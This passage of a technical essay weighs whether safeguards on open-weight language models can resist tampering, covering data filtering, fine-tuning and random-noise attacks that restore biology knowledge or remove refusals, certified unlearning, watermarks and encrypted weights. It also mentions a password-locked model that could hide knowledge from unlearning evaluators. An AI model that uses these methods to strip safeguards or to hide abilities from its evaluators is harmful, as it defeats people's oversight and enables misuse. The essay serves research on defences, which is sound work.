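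The figure for document filtering is far lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on its style, which a model can learn from a few papers without learning much medicine. After a longer attack, the suppressed models still did worse on medical benchmarks than models with only document filtering, though they had converged with the token-filtered ones. The token count also reflects training time, since an attacker with fewer papers could train on them repeatedly. A dataset smaller than 2.09 million tokens might therefore work.

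### Does slow training mean that an attacker needs more data?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* by rescaling the models in its October 2026 test, but it used a different attack. It trained the models once on each of 1,172 WMDP-bio questions and kept 100 others for testing. Each run took 293 updates of plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and three seeds varied the order of the questions. The table gives average accuracy and the median number of updates before recorded training accuracy first reached 60%.

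| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on the biology texts, look more resistant than the filtered one. A gap in training speed therefore needn't come from the missing texts. On the held-out questions, however, rescaling closed only 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap.

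The experimenters sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never sped up the unfiltered one. If rescaling can also make the unfiltered model train faster, some of the original gap might return. They also don't show that the chosen scale was the best for the filtered model. The paper's own argument about equivalent weights implies that a fair comparison should use the fastest version of each model.

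The remaining six-point gap on held-out questions is weak evidence in either direction. With 100 questions, the gap is six correct answers on average, and scores varied between seeds by several points. The test also did not exclude questions that a model can guess from the answer options, so the filtered model's 45.3% before rescaling could reflect test-taking skill as easily as knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

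Even a fair comparison of training speeds wouldn't show how much data an attacker needs for each model. The slow version of the one-weight model needed thousands of steps, but every step could reuse the same example. An attacker can rescale a model before training without using any examples, so if $\mathcal K$ includes this rescaling and its reverse, $N(\theta)$ is the same for both versions.

A model that trains quickly may still need a lot of data. It may memorize every fact it receives and know nothing about the rest. Training until accuracy on held-out questions stops improving would show more clearly what an attacker can achieve with a given dataset. A better experiment would do this for both models at several dataset sizes, searching over scales and learning rates for each. If the filtered model still needed more training questions to reach the same held-out accuracy, that would be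 good evidence that filtering had made data more important. The evidence would cover only the algorithms tried, since a new one might use the same questions better.

### Substitutes for scarce data

A shortage of purpose-made examples matters only if attackers can't use other data instead, and public text is the obvious substitute. Texts that a developer filters out of a public web corpus are still on the web, and the WMDP documents include published papers. Filtering should protect best against harms that depend on unpublished results or practical experience, but those harms are hard to measure with a public benchmark.

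In some cases an attacker doesn't need to train the model on the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer without a passage from a paper and easy with one. The filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers made the models resist this attack, but fine-tuning combined with the passages defeated every defense tested. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could add more if the work requires combining many passages.

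An attacker could expand a small collection with synthetic examples written by another model. These can restate known facts or present them in a more useful form, but rephrasing can't supply a fact that neither the model writing them nor its sources had. Synthetic examples are also hard to evaluate. As a defense, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology texts with errors and mixed the results into training, but this often raised the filtered models' biology scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biology in general, and so better at exploiting clues in the questions. An attacker's synthetic data could likewise raise a test score without teaching the model anything true.

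Training on another model's answers can also damage the student. The 2026 post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models lost some of their abilities after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, even though both teachers were stronger. How improbable the answers were under the student model explained little of the decline. Such damage could take a tampered model out of the harmful set, because a successful attack has to preserve general ability, although mild damage might not matter to the attacker.

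The teacher model also has to be able to answer questions about the subject without refusing. A few answers may be enough if the student model already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to be shown how to use it. Otherwise, the attacker needs a teacher that will supply the knowledge in detail. Someone with access to such a teacher already has much of what tampering was meant to provide, though a private model that no company can monitor or withdraw would still be worth having.

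## Whether a short distance or description means a cheap attack

Weight-space distance and description length are set-based measures. They describe which harmful models exist within some limit, but not how anyone would find one. Recovery time is trajectory-based because it follows the path of a particular algorithm. The advantage of set-based measures is that an attacker can't escape them by changing the learning rate. The objection is that a nearby harmful model poses little danger if nobody can find it, and finding it takes an algorithm. The dispute is about whether anyone can state how much compute an attack needs without naming the algorithm.

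### Knowledge locked with a key

Suppose a developer encrypts a file of harmful knowledge with a 128-bit key, stores the result among a model's weights and deletes the key. Anyone who has a copy of the key can read the file in seconds, using a program that contains the key and a short decoder of perhaps 2,000 bits. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker without the key can only try the $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys one by one. At a trillion keys per second, trying them all would take about $10^{19}$ years.

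The description length of this attack is at most about 2,128 bits, less than half the 4,358 bits that Olmo3-32B needed for math. The distance can be small too, since the file could be an adapter that moves the weights no farther than ordinary fine-tuning. By both measures, the release is easy to attack, yet an attacker without the key would do better to train a new model.

The shortest program may not contain the key. It could instead try every key until one produces readable text, which could save some of the key's 128 bits but would take up to $10^{19}$ years to run.

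Locked knowledge could also mislead people who test unlearning. An unlearning method might leave a model able to recall dangerous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If the lock also withstood fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger's test would recover nothing, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the facts were gone. A model's weights can easily hold an encrypted file, but nobody appears to have shown a language model that locks away what it learned in pretraining so well that fine-tuning can't recover it. Such a lock would be unusual, since fine-tuning has quickly defeated most safeguards.

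### Counting time as well as length

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes both the length of a program and its running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes it as one of the most prominent measures of its type. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) writes it in bits, as the smallest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time. Applied to a harmful task $T$ and released weights $\theta$, it becomes

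$$Kt(T_\phi\mid\theta)=\min_P\big\{\mathrm{len}(P)+\log_2\mathrm{time}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\phi\big\}$$

where the time covers everything the program does, including answering a fixed number of test questions.

Suppose the locked file's decoder takes $d$ bits and one decryption takes $t_0$ steps. The program that contains the key then has a total of $128+d+\log_2t_0$. The program that searches for the key saves those 128 bits but needs some extra code for the loop and the test. It also runs up to $2^{128}$ times as long, which adds up to 128 to the logarithm. The two totals are therefore nearly the same, and a short program no longer gets a low total if it runs almost forever. Each key bit the attacker has to guess doubles the search, so an attacker who already knew 88 of the 128 bits would have $2^{40}$ keys left to try.

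This measure also extends the earlier counting bound to compute. If an attack uses $k$ bits of code and data and runs for $t$ steps, then

$$Kt(T_\phi\mid\theta)\le k+\log_2t+c$$

for a small constant $c$. If somebody proved that the left side was larger than the right, every attack with that much information and time would fail, whatever its algorithm.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) describes a search that is in theory the fastest possible, within a constant factor, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The search tries candidates in order of increasing $Kt$. It can do this by running all programs side by side and giving each program of length $\ell$ a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. If no program is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most one.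 An attack of length $\ell$ that takes $t$ steps then finishes after roughly $2^\ell t$ steps in total.

In that sense the compute required doesn't depend on the algorithm, but the constant factor, $2^\ell$, makes the result useless in practice. For the 4,358-bit math program, this factor has more than 1,300 digits. An attacker who already knows about fine-tuning avoids that extra compute.

Nobody can calculate $Kt$ exactly for a real model. Unlike plain description length, $Kt$ is computable in principle, by running every program whose length plus log running time is within a given total. But this takes exponential time, so even a total of a few hundred bits is out of reach. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) distinguish between whether a short description exists and whether anyone can find or recognize it efficiently. The second question,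 they explain, is closely tied to unsolved problems about whether secure cryptography is possible.

$Kt$ also counts one extra bit of length as much as a doubling of compute. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on 1,350 examples of 500 tokens each takes about $3\times10^{16}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That compute adds 55 bits to $Kt$, while the data could add more than a million. Using a million times as much compute would add only 20 bits, less than the 76 bits in one compressed math example. This weighting is right for a secret key, which the attacker has to guess, but it makes no sense for a dataset that anyone can download. $Kt$, like plain description length, should therefore let the program read public data without counting that data toward its length.

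### Why guessing a key is harder than fine-tuning

Successful fine-tuning attacks use far more than 128 bits of data and still finish within hours. Fine-tuning is easier than guessing a 128-bit key because the attacker can see partial progress. If a lock showed how many of the 128 key bits were correct, the attacker could change one bit at a time, keep each change that helped and open the lock in about 129 tries. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output as meaningless as a key with sixty wrong bits, so finding a key of the same length can take up to $2^{121}$ times as many tries.

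A short description of a harmful model implies an easy attack only if the attacker already has the description or can approach it by steps that show progress. A training loss usually makes such steps possible, because it falls a little when the model gets a little better at the harmful task, and its gradient indicates how to change all the weights at once.

### How many nearby models are harmful

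An attacker can also search without any gradient, by adding random noise to the weights and testing the result. Let $\epsilon$ be a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one per weight, and let $\sigma$ set the size of the noise. The density of harmful models around the release is

$$p=\Pr\big[\theta+\sigma\epsilon\in H\big]$$

If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of trials up to the first success is

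$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac1p$$

In attacks that search over random seeds, if each seed works with probability $p$, finding one that works takes about $1/p$ trials and recording it takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The number of trials is therefore about two to the power of the number of bits.

The table also gives estimated compute, assuming an eight-billion-weight model answers 200 test questions per trial, at 500 tokens per question and two operations per weight per token.

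| Harmful fraction $p$ | Expected trials | Bits to name a success | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7 | $1.6\times10^{17}$ |
| $2^{-40}$ | 1.1 trillion | 40 | $1.8\times10^{27}$ |

At 1%, random search needs about five times as much compute as the fine-tuning run above. At $2^{-40}$, it needs more than 70,000 times as much as pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, so an attacker would train from scratch instead, even though 40 bits is only five bytes.

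High density thus guarantees both a short description and a search that takes little compute, given a way to score the results. Low density doesn't guarantee that an attack takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model becomes harmful once its weights move by $7.05\sigma$ in one particular direction. A normal variable exceeds 7.05 standard deviations with probability about $2^{-40}$, so random search needs about a trillion trials. With $\sigma=0.001$, the nearest harmful model is only 0.007 away. Random noise moves eight billion weights by $0.001\times\sqrt{8\times10^9}\approx89$ in total, more than 12,000 times as far, but it typically moves them by only about 0.001 in that direction. An attacker whose gradient points in that direction succeeds in one step.

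### Random noise and refusals

Safety-trained language models show a similar contrast. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to four open models and found what they called a safety basin. Within some range of noise, the models refused harmful requests as reliably as before, but beyond that range refusals collapsed abruptly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models out of the basin.

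The distance at which a safeguard fails depends heavily on the direction of the change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random changes with chosen ones of the same length in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Moderate random noise left the models' benchmark scores unchanged, whereas even a small step in the worst direction destroyed all their abilities. A direction found by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data was more useful to an attacker, because it removed refusals and left the other abilities intact. *AsFT* (2025) likewise reports that a model stays safe when moved far in the direction of its safety training but quickly becomes unsafe when moved in harmful directions.

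They also established, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. Nearly 10% of directions could still be harmful, in which case an attacker would need about ten tries to find one. By the same calculation as for failed attack runs, an evaluator would need to sample about five trillion directions without finding a harmful one to show that the harmful fraction was below $2^{-40}$.

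Density also depends on the noise level, which the attacker chooses. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safe region was as wide as the region in which the models kept their basic abilities, so noise strong enough to remove refusals would tend to destroy those abilities too. In the Mistral model, the safe region was much narrower. At some noise levels between the limits of the two regions, a large share of random changes might put that model in the harmful set, though the study did not measure this share.

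The same paper derives a bound that holds for every fine-tuning algorithm. Let $\bar S(\theta)$ be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of a model with random noise added to its weights, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. For any modified weights $\theta'$,

$$\bar S(\theta')\ge\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta)\big)-\frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This links density to distance, but only weakly. With $\sigma=0.003$ and an average score of 0.9, the bound stays above 0.5 only up to a distance of 0.0038. A single AdamW step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move a model with seven billion weights by about 0.08, more than twenty times as far. The bound also applies only to the average over noisy models, and an attacker can run the modified model without noise.

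### Neural thickets

For harmless tasks, improved models may be surprisingly common near the original. Gan and Isola (March 2026) reported in *Neural Thickets* that large pretrained models have many task specialists around them. They added noise with $\sigma=0.001$ to Qwen2.5 models and counted how many of 500 noisy copies matched or beat the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

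These shares overstate how common real improvement is. Even if noise had no effect on ability, about half the copies would match or beat the original through chance in the scoring. Part of the trend may therefore occur because noise harms large models less. But the share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five points, also rose with model size.

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt, which generates up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. Specifying which 50 of the 5,000 copies to keep takes about 400 bits, so the program that describes the result is very short. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller without voting. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.8% on GSM8K before the search, 67.9% with the best single copy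 and 76.4% with the vote.

At $\sigma=0.001$, noise moves a model with 32 billion weights by about 179, over a hundred times as far as RMU moved its much smaller model, yet most of the noisy copies still do well at math. If harmful tasks behaved the same way, distance would be a poor measure of resistance, which would depend instead on how many models at that distance are harmful.

Even without gradients, an attacker can search such a neighborhood in fewer trials than blind sampling needs. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, used earlier scores to choose which changes to try next. In most settings, their 200 trials matched or beat the best single model from 1,000 random trials. So $1/p$ is the expected number of trials for blind sampling, and other gradient-free searches may need fewer.

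One of their ten runs on a model with three billion weights found a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, compared with an average of 19.7% over all ten. Later runs didn't find the region containing that copy again, even when they searched the same 64-dimensional slice of weight space, where a short list of coordinates is enough to specify the copy.

### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced most of these gains without changing any weights. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The researchers added a random number to each token's score, kept those numbers fixed for all questions, and then selected and voted as RandOpt does. Under the original protocol, the results did not differ significantly from those of weight noise on 22 of 28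 model-task combinations. Of the other six, the frozen model did significantly better on three and significantly worse on three.

They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, sampling several answers and taking a vote reached 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for weight noise. The best single noisy copy gained 11 points on the examples used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones, so most of its apparent gain was luck in the selection.

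This changes what the high density means. The frozen model is at distance zero from the release, so its gains can't come from reaching a better point in weight space. The two methods have similar description lengths, since both need only a list of seeds and a short script. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure around pretrained weights. The largest language model they tested had seven billion weights, whereas the highest densities came from a model with 32 billion.

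Neither study tested a safeguard or a harmful task. Random preferences among tokens might disturb a refusal, which can depend on the first few words of an answer, but they can't add facts that filtering kept out of the model. Even in the original study, a large part of the gain on one math test came from answers in the right format. Voting also works only where a program can count matching answers, which rules out most long instructions.

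A direct test would add noise at several levels to copies of an unlearned or filtered model, then count the copies that regain the harmful knowledge and keep their general ability. It would also check those copies on new questions. A high count would show that the release is easy to attack even without gradients, but a low count would rule out only blind sampling as an attack.

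## What can be guaranteed against every attack

A guarantee against every attack needs a proof, because failed attacks and random samples can't show that an untried algorithm would fail. The clearest example is certified unlearning, from privacy research, in which a developer removes data from a trained model and proves that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model trained without the data.

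### Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new model without it, but this is expensive. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, looked for faster methods with a similar assurance. Training involves random choices, so the same procedure can produce many different models, each with some probability. Let $\theta_U$ be the unlearned model and $\theta_R$ a model retrained without the data. The removal is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-certified if

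$$\Pr[\theta_U\in T]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_R\in T]+\delta$$

for every set $T$ of models, and if the same inequality holds with $\theta_U$ and $\theta_R$ swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, the two procedures produce nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities.

Because the inequality holds for every set, it also limits every attack. Take any deterministic attack $A$, and let $T$ be the set of all models that $A$ would turn into members of the harmful set $H$. The attack then succeeds on a model exactly when that model is in $T$, so

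$$\Pr[A(\theta_U)\in H]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(\theta_R)\in H]+\delta$$

If the attack uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each possible list of them, and therefore on average. The argument doesn't depend on how $A$ works, so $A$ can fine-tune at any learning rate, rescale the weights first or use a method that nobody has invented. If $A$ stops when a given budget runs out, the inequality holds at that budget.

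With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, for example, $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 1.105, so an attack that makes the retrained model harmful 1% of the time can make the unlearned model harmful at most 1.12% of the time. Applying the swapped inequality to the attack's failures gives a second ceiling on its success rate against the unlearned model, $1-e^{-\epsilon}(1-p-\delta)$, where $p$ is its success rate on the retrained model. The table gives the lower of the two ceilings for the same $\delta$.

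| $\epsilon$ | Ceiling if $p=0$ | Ceiling if $p=1\%$ | Ceiling if $p=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1.12% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

At $\epsilon=5$, the certificate is nearly worthless against any attack that works on the retrained model even 1% of the time.

Attacks can disprove a claimed certificate. If an attack succeeds on 95% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones, $\epsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$, ignoring $\delta$. In the experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, fine-tuning on the retained pictures brought back the forgotten airplanes in several unlearned models but not in the retrained one, so those unlearning methods are very unlikely to have had a small $\epsilon$.

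The guarantee covers an attacker who has the deleted data, because the definition treats that data as fixed and $A$ can contain a copy. It doesn't cover an attacker who has the model from before the deletion, so it is of little use to a developer who has already published the original weights.

### What even a perfect certificate leaves open

If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, the unlearned model would be exactly as resistant as the retrained one, which may not be very resistant. For dangerous biology, the retrained model is one trained on filtered data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* reached 60% accuracy on its training questions after a median of 150 updates. Even with a perfect certificate, the same attack could work just as well on the unlearned model.

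A certificate also covers a list of examples, whereas a developer wants to remove an ability, which the model may have learned from other examples too. An image classifier retrained without 500 typical airplanes still recognized them, and a language model retrained without virology papers may infer some of their content from textbooks. In the extreme case of the model with one trainable weight, a single training step could make the released model harmful even though its training had excluded all the harmful data.

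A certificate describes the probabilities of a whole training procedure, so outsiders can't check it by inspecting the released weights. They have to trust the developer's account of the procedure. Casper and colleagues describe early work on cryptographic proofs of training, which would let a developer show that a model came from a specified process while keeping the details private.

### Which models have certificates

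Guo and colleagues proved their results for linear models with convex losses. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and training minimizes $\tfrac12\sum(w-y)^2$ over the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The best weight is their mean, 5. To delete the 9, their method takes one step that accounts for curvature:

$$w'=w+\frac{g}{q}$$

Here $g=5-9=-4$ is the deleted example's gradient and $q=2$ is the curvature of the remaining loss. The result is 3, exactly the mean of 2 and 4. For least-squares loss, the step is always exact, so $\epsilon$ is zero.

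For other convex losses, such as the one in logistic regression, the step leaves a small error, which can still reveal the deleted data. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a particular weight is zero unless the model has seen a particular data point. If that weight is tiny but not zero after unlearning, the model is very close to the retrained one in weight space, yet someone who inspects the weight can tell that the data point was in the training data. To hide the error, they add a large enough random term to the loss during the original training. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the developer has to retrain once the bound on the accumulated error in the gradient exceeds about 0.23 times the standard deviation of the noise.

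This worked well for linear classifiers on top of a fixed network. In one test on a million pictures of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and the method could then remove the influence of more than 10,000 pictures at $\epsilon=1$ before the model needed retraining. But the fixed network had been trained on a separate set of public images, which the certificate didn't cover. An equivalent certificate for a language model wouldn't cover anything the model learned in pretraining.

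To cover a whole network, they used differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect training. They trained a small image network with two convolutional layers this way, then added a linear classifier from which they could delete data. On photographs of house numbers, with $\epsilon$ at about 0.1 for ten deletions, the combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

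Ten deletions is very few compared with the 24,453 WMDP documents used to attack *Deep Ignorance*. Under differential privacy, the guaranteed $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of examples removed. At 0.01 per example, removing all of those documents would give an $\epsilon$ of about 245, and $e^{245}$ has more than 100 digits. Keeping the total $\epsilon$ at 1 would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00004 per document.

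Later work has applied the definition to other models, including networks that calculate probabilities through layers of sums and products (*Certified Data Removal in Sum-Product Networks*, 2022). *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that store the curvature for every pair of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, these methods would have to store $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, or 128 exabytes at two bytes each. They also assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

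Qiao and colleagues instead record how each training example affected the path of training, then delete an example by adding one vector to the weights. They report that their guarantee extends to non-convex losses under certain regularity conditions. Each example's vector has one entry per weight, so an eight-billion-weight model would need 16 gigabytes of storage per training example. Nobody appears to have published a useful $\epsilon$ for a language model of that size.

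### A watermark the attacker can't aim at

Certified unlearning defines its guarantee by comparison with another model. Cryptographic guarantees instead rely on the attacker lacking a secret or facing a problem too hard to compute. The watermark by Christ and colleagues is the nearest example for open weights, and its proof relies on what the attacker doesn't know rather than on a hard computational problem.

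The last layer of some language models adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. Christ and colleagues add a small random number to each bias and keep these random numbers as a secret key. Tokens with a positive addition then appear slightly more often. Someone with the key can detect this in about 300 tokens of text if the text is varied enough.

Geometry makes the watermark hard to remove. With $n$ tokens in the vocabulary and random numbers of standard deviation $s$, the watermark is a vector of length about $s\sqrt n$. An attacker who doesn't know its direction has to guess. If the attacker changes the biases by a vector of length $\lVert u\rVert$, only about $\lVert u\rVert/\sqrt n$ of it will typically lie along the watermark. To cancel the watermark, that part has to be about $s\sqrt n$, which gives

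$$\lVert u\rVert\approx s\,n$$

The attacker's change must therefore be about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ times as long as the watermark, ignoring constants, which is very roughly 100 times for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A change that large ruins the text. In tests on OPT-6.7B, adding enough random noise to halve the detection rate reduced the text's quality score to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for the original model.

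The proof assumes that, as far as the attacker can tell, the original biases are spread symmetrically around the released ones. That is often false. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that many open models have no biases in the last layer. The proof doesn't apply in that case, because the attacker knows that the original values were zero and can delete the added biases.

*OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the last layer's main weight matrix, so it doesn't depend on biases. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) derives an exact lower bound on how much evidence of such a watermark survives a restricted class of changes. In its experiments, detection stayed between 85.6% and 94.8% after rounding the weights to eight bits or pruning 30% of them. But 500 steps of parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduced it to 28.8% on Llama-2-7B and 11.6%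 on Mistral-7B. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), which tested several schemes including the one by Christ and colleagues, likewise concludes that durable watermarks remain an open problem.

Christ and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang, Edelman and others that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any language-model watermark.

### From a watermark to a missing ability

Suppose a developer hid a harmful ability by adding secret random noise to the weights. By the same geometry, an attacker guessing at random would struggle to undo the noise. But an attacker with a few harmful questions and answers can calculate a gradient that shows how to change the weights. They also don't need to recover the original model, since any model in the harmful set will do. Removing a watermark is harder because the attacker can't measure progress without the secret key.

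In a proof based on computational hardness, cryptographers usually show how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem they believe is infeasible, such as breaking a cipher. For dangerous biology, no such proof can cover every budget, because someone with enough compute and textbooks could train a harmful model without the released model, and doing so wouldn't help anyone break a cipher. The proof could apply only to budgets too small for that training. Finding that limit would require a lower bound on the resources needed to learn biology, and there is no known way to prove one.

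Hardness can protect information that exists nowhere else, such as an encrypted file or the random identifiers in the counting argument. A developer could try to put a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model and encrypt that part. But if nobody will ever have the key, leaving the part out is simpler and at least as safe. Tse and colleagues describe recent work that separates selected abilities into modules during pretraining so that the developer can withhold them. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale. An attacker could still try to teach the remaining model the missing abilities.

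### Encrypted weights and locked hardware

Encryption is more useful if some people may use the protected weights and others may not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses Deep-Lock, a method that encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with the key can modify it, but calls such approaches "early-stage and technically demanding." A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an authorized user can copy and publish them unless the hardware hides the decrypted weights from its owner.

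In *Gradient Immunity*, the provider leaves most of the weights open to fine-tuning but protects a small group that matters for safety, for instance by freezing or encrypting them. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker can train only the exposed weights. Freezing alone can't enforce this, because anyone who has the file can change any number in it. The guarantee therefore depends on the encryption or hardware that prevents the attacker from changing the protected weights.

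Casper and colleagues consider two stronger arrangements. One ties a model to secure hardware that will run only approved models, but many developers and users can't afford the specialized equipment this requires. The other uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers directly. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, so Llama-3-8B is at least a hundred times too large.

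In both cases, users can't run the model independently, so Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense. They suggest using both approaches as intermediate steps before a full release, but the protection ends once the developer publishes the ordinary weights.

The impossibility results for tamper resistance are narrower than the one for watermarks. The theorem by Rosati and colleagues covers only defenses that slow training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* rules out only certificates based on mutual information alone, and accepts that filtering and unlearning may still help. It leaves open whether a measure of the model's local sensitivity to weight changes could support a guarantee. Neither result shows that every safeguard must fail within a small budget.

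### Friction or proof

Researchers who don't expect a general guarantee often describe the goal as friction, meaning extra work for the attacker. Casper and colleagues take this view because they think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. But they also say it is unclear whether developers can add enough friction to matter.

Others are more confident that making attacks harder is useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although it is still concerned about highly motivated attackers. Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing down training, mainly to guard against accidental misuse, and add that doing so could reduce a developer's liability.

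Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a developer's argument for releasing weights without waiting for proof of safety. The company proposes thorough safety testing, staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. A supporter of this approach could add that closed models have no proof of safety either. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even heavily protected ones remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. The comparison is limited, because the developer of a closed model can fix it after somebody finds a weakness.

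Tse and colleagues set a stricter standard, recommending full release only if the risk would also remain broadly acceptable for modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. Under this rule, a removable safeguard can't justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous. They don't require a mathematical proof, and they regard data filtering as one of the most durable defenses available. But they say risk estimates for open models should carry wider uncertainty than those for models behind a controlled interface.

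For models in between, they recommend staged or restricted access. Their example is GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 by Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Much of this disagreement depends on which attackers matter for a release decision. Suppose 10,000 people try to remove a safeguard, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of success. On average, ten succeed. The chance that nobody succeeds is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%, and one successful attacker can publish the result for everyone else. Friction offers better protection against accidental tampering, because people who weaken a safeguard by mistake aren't looking for a harmful copy to download.
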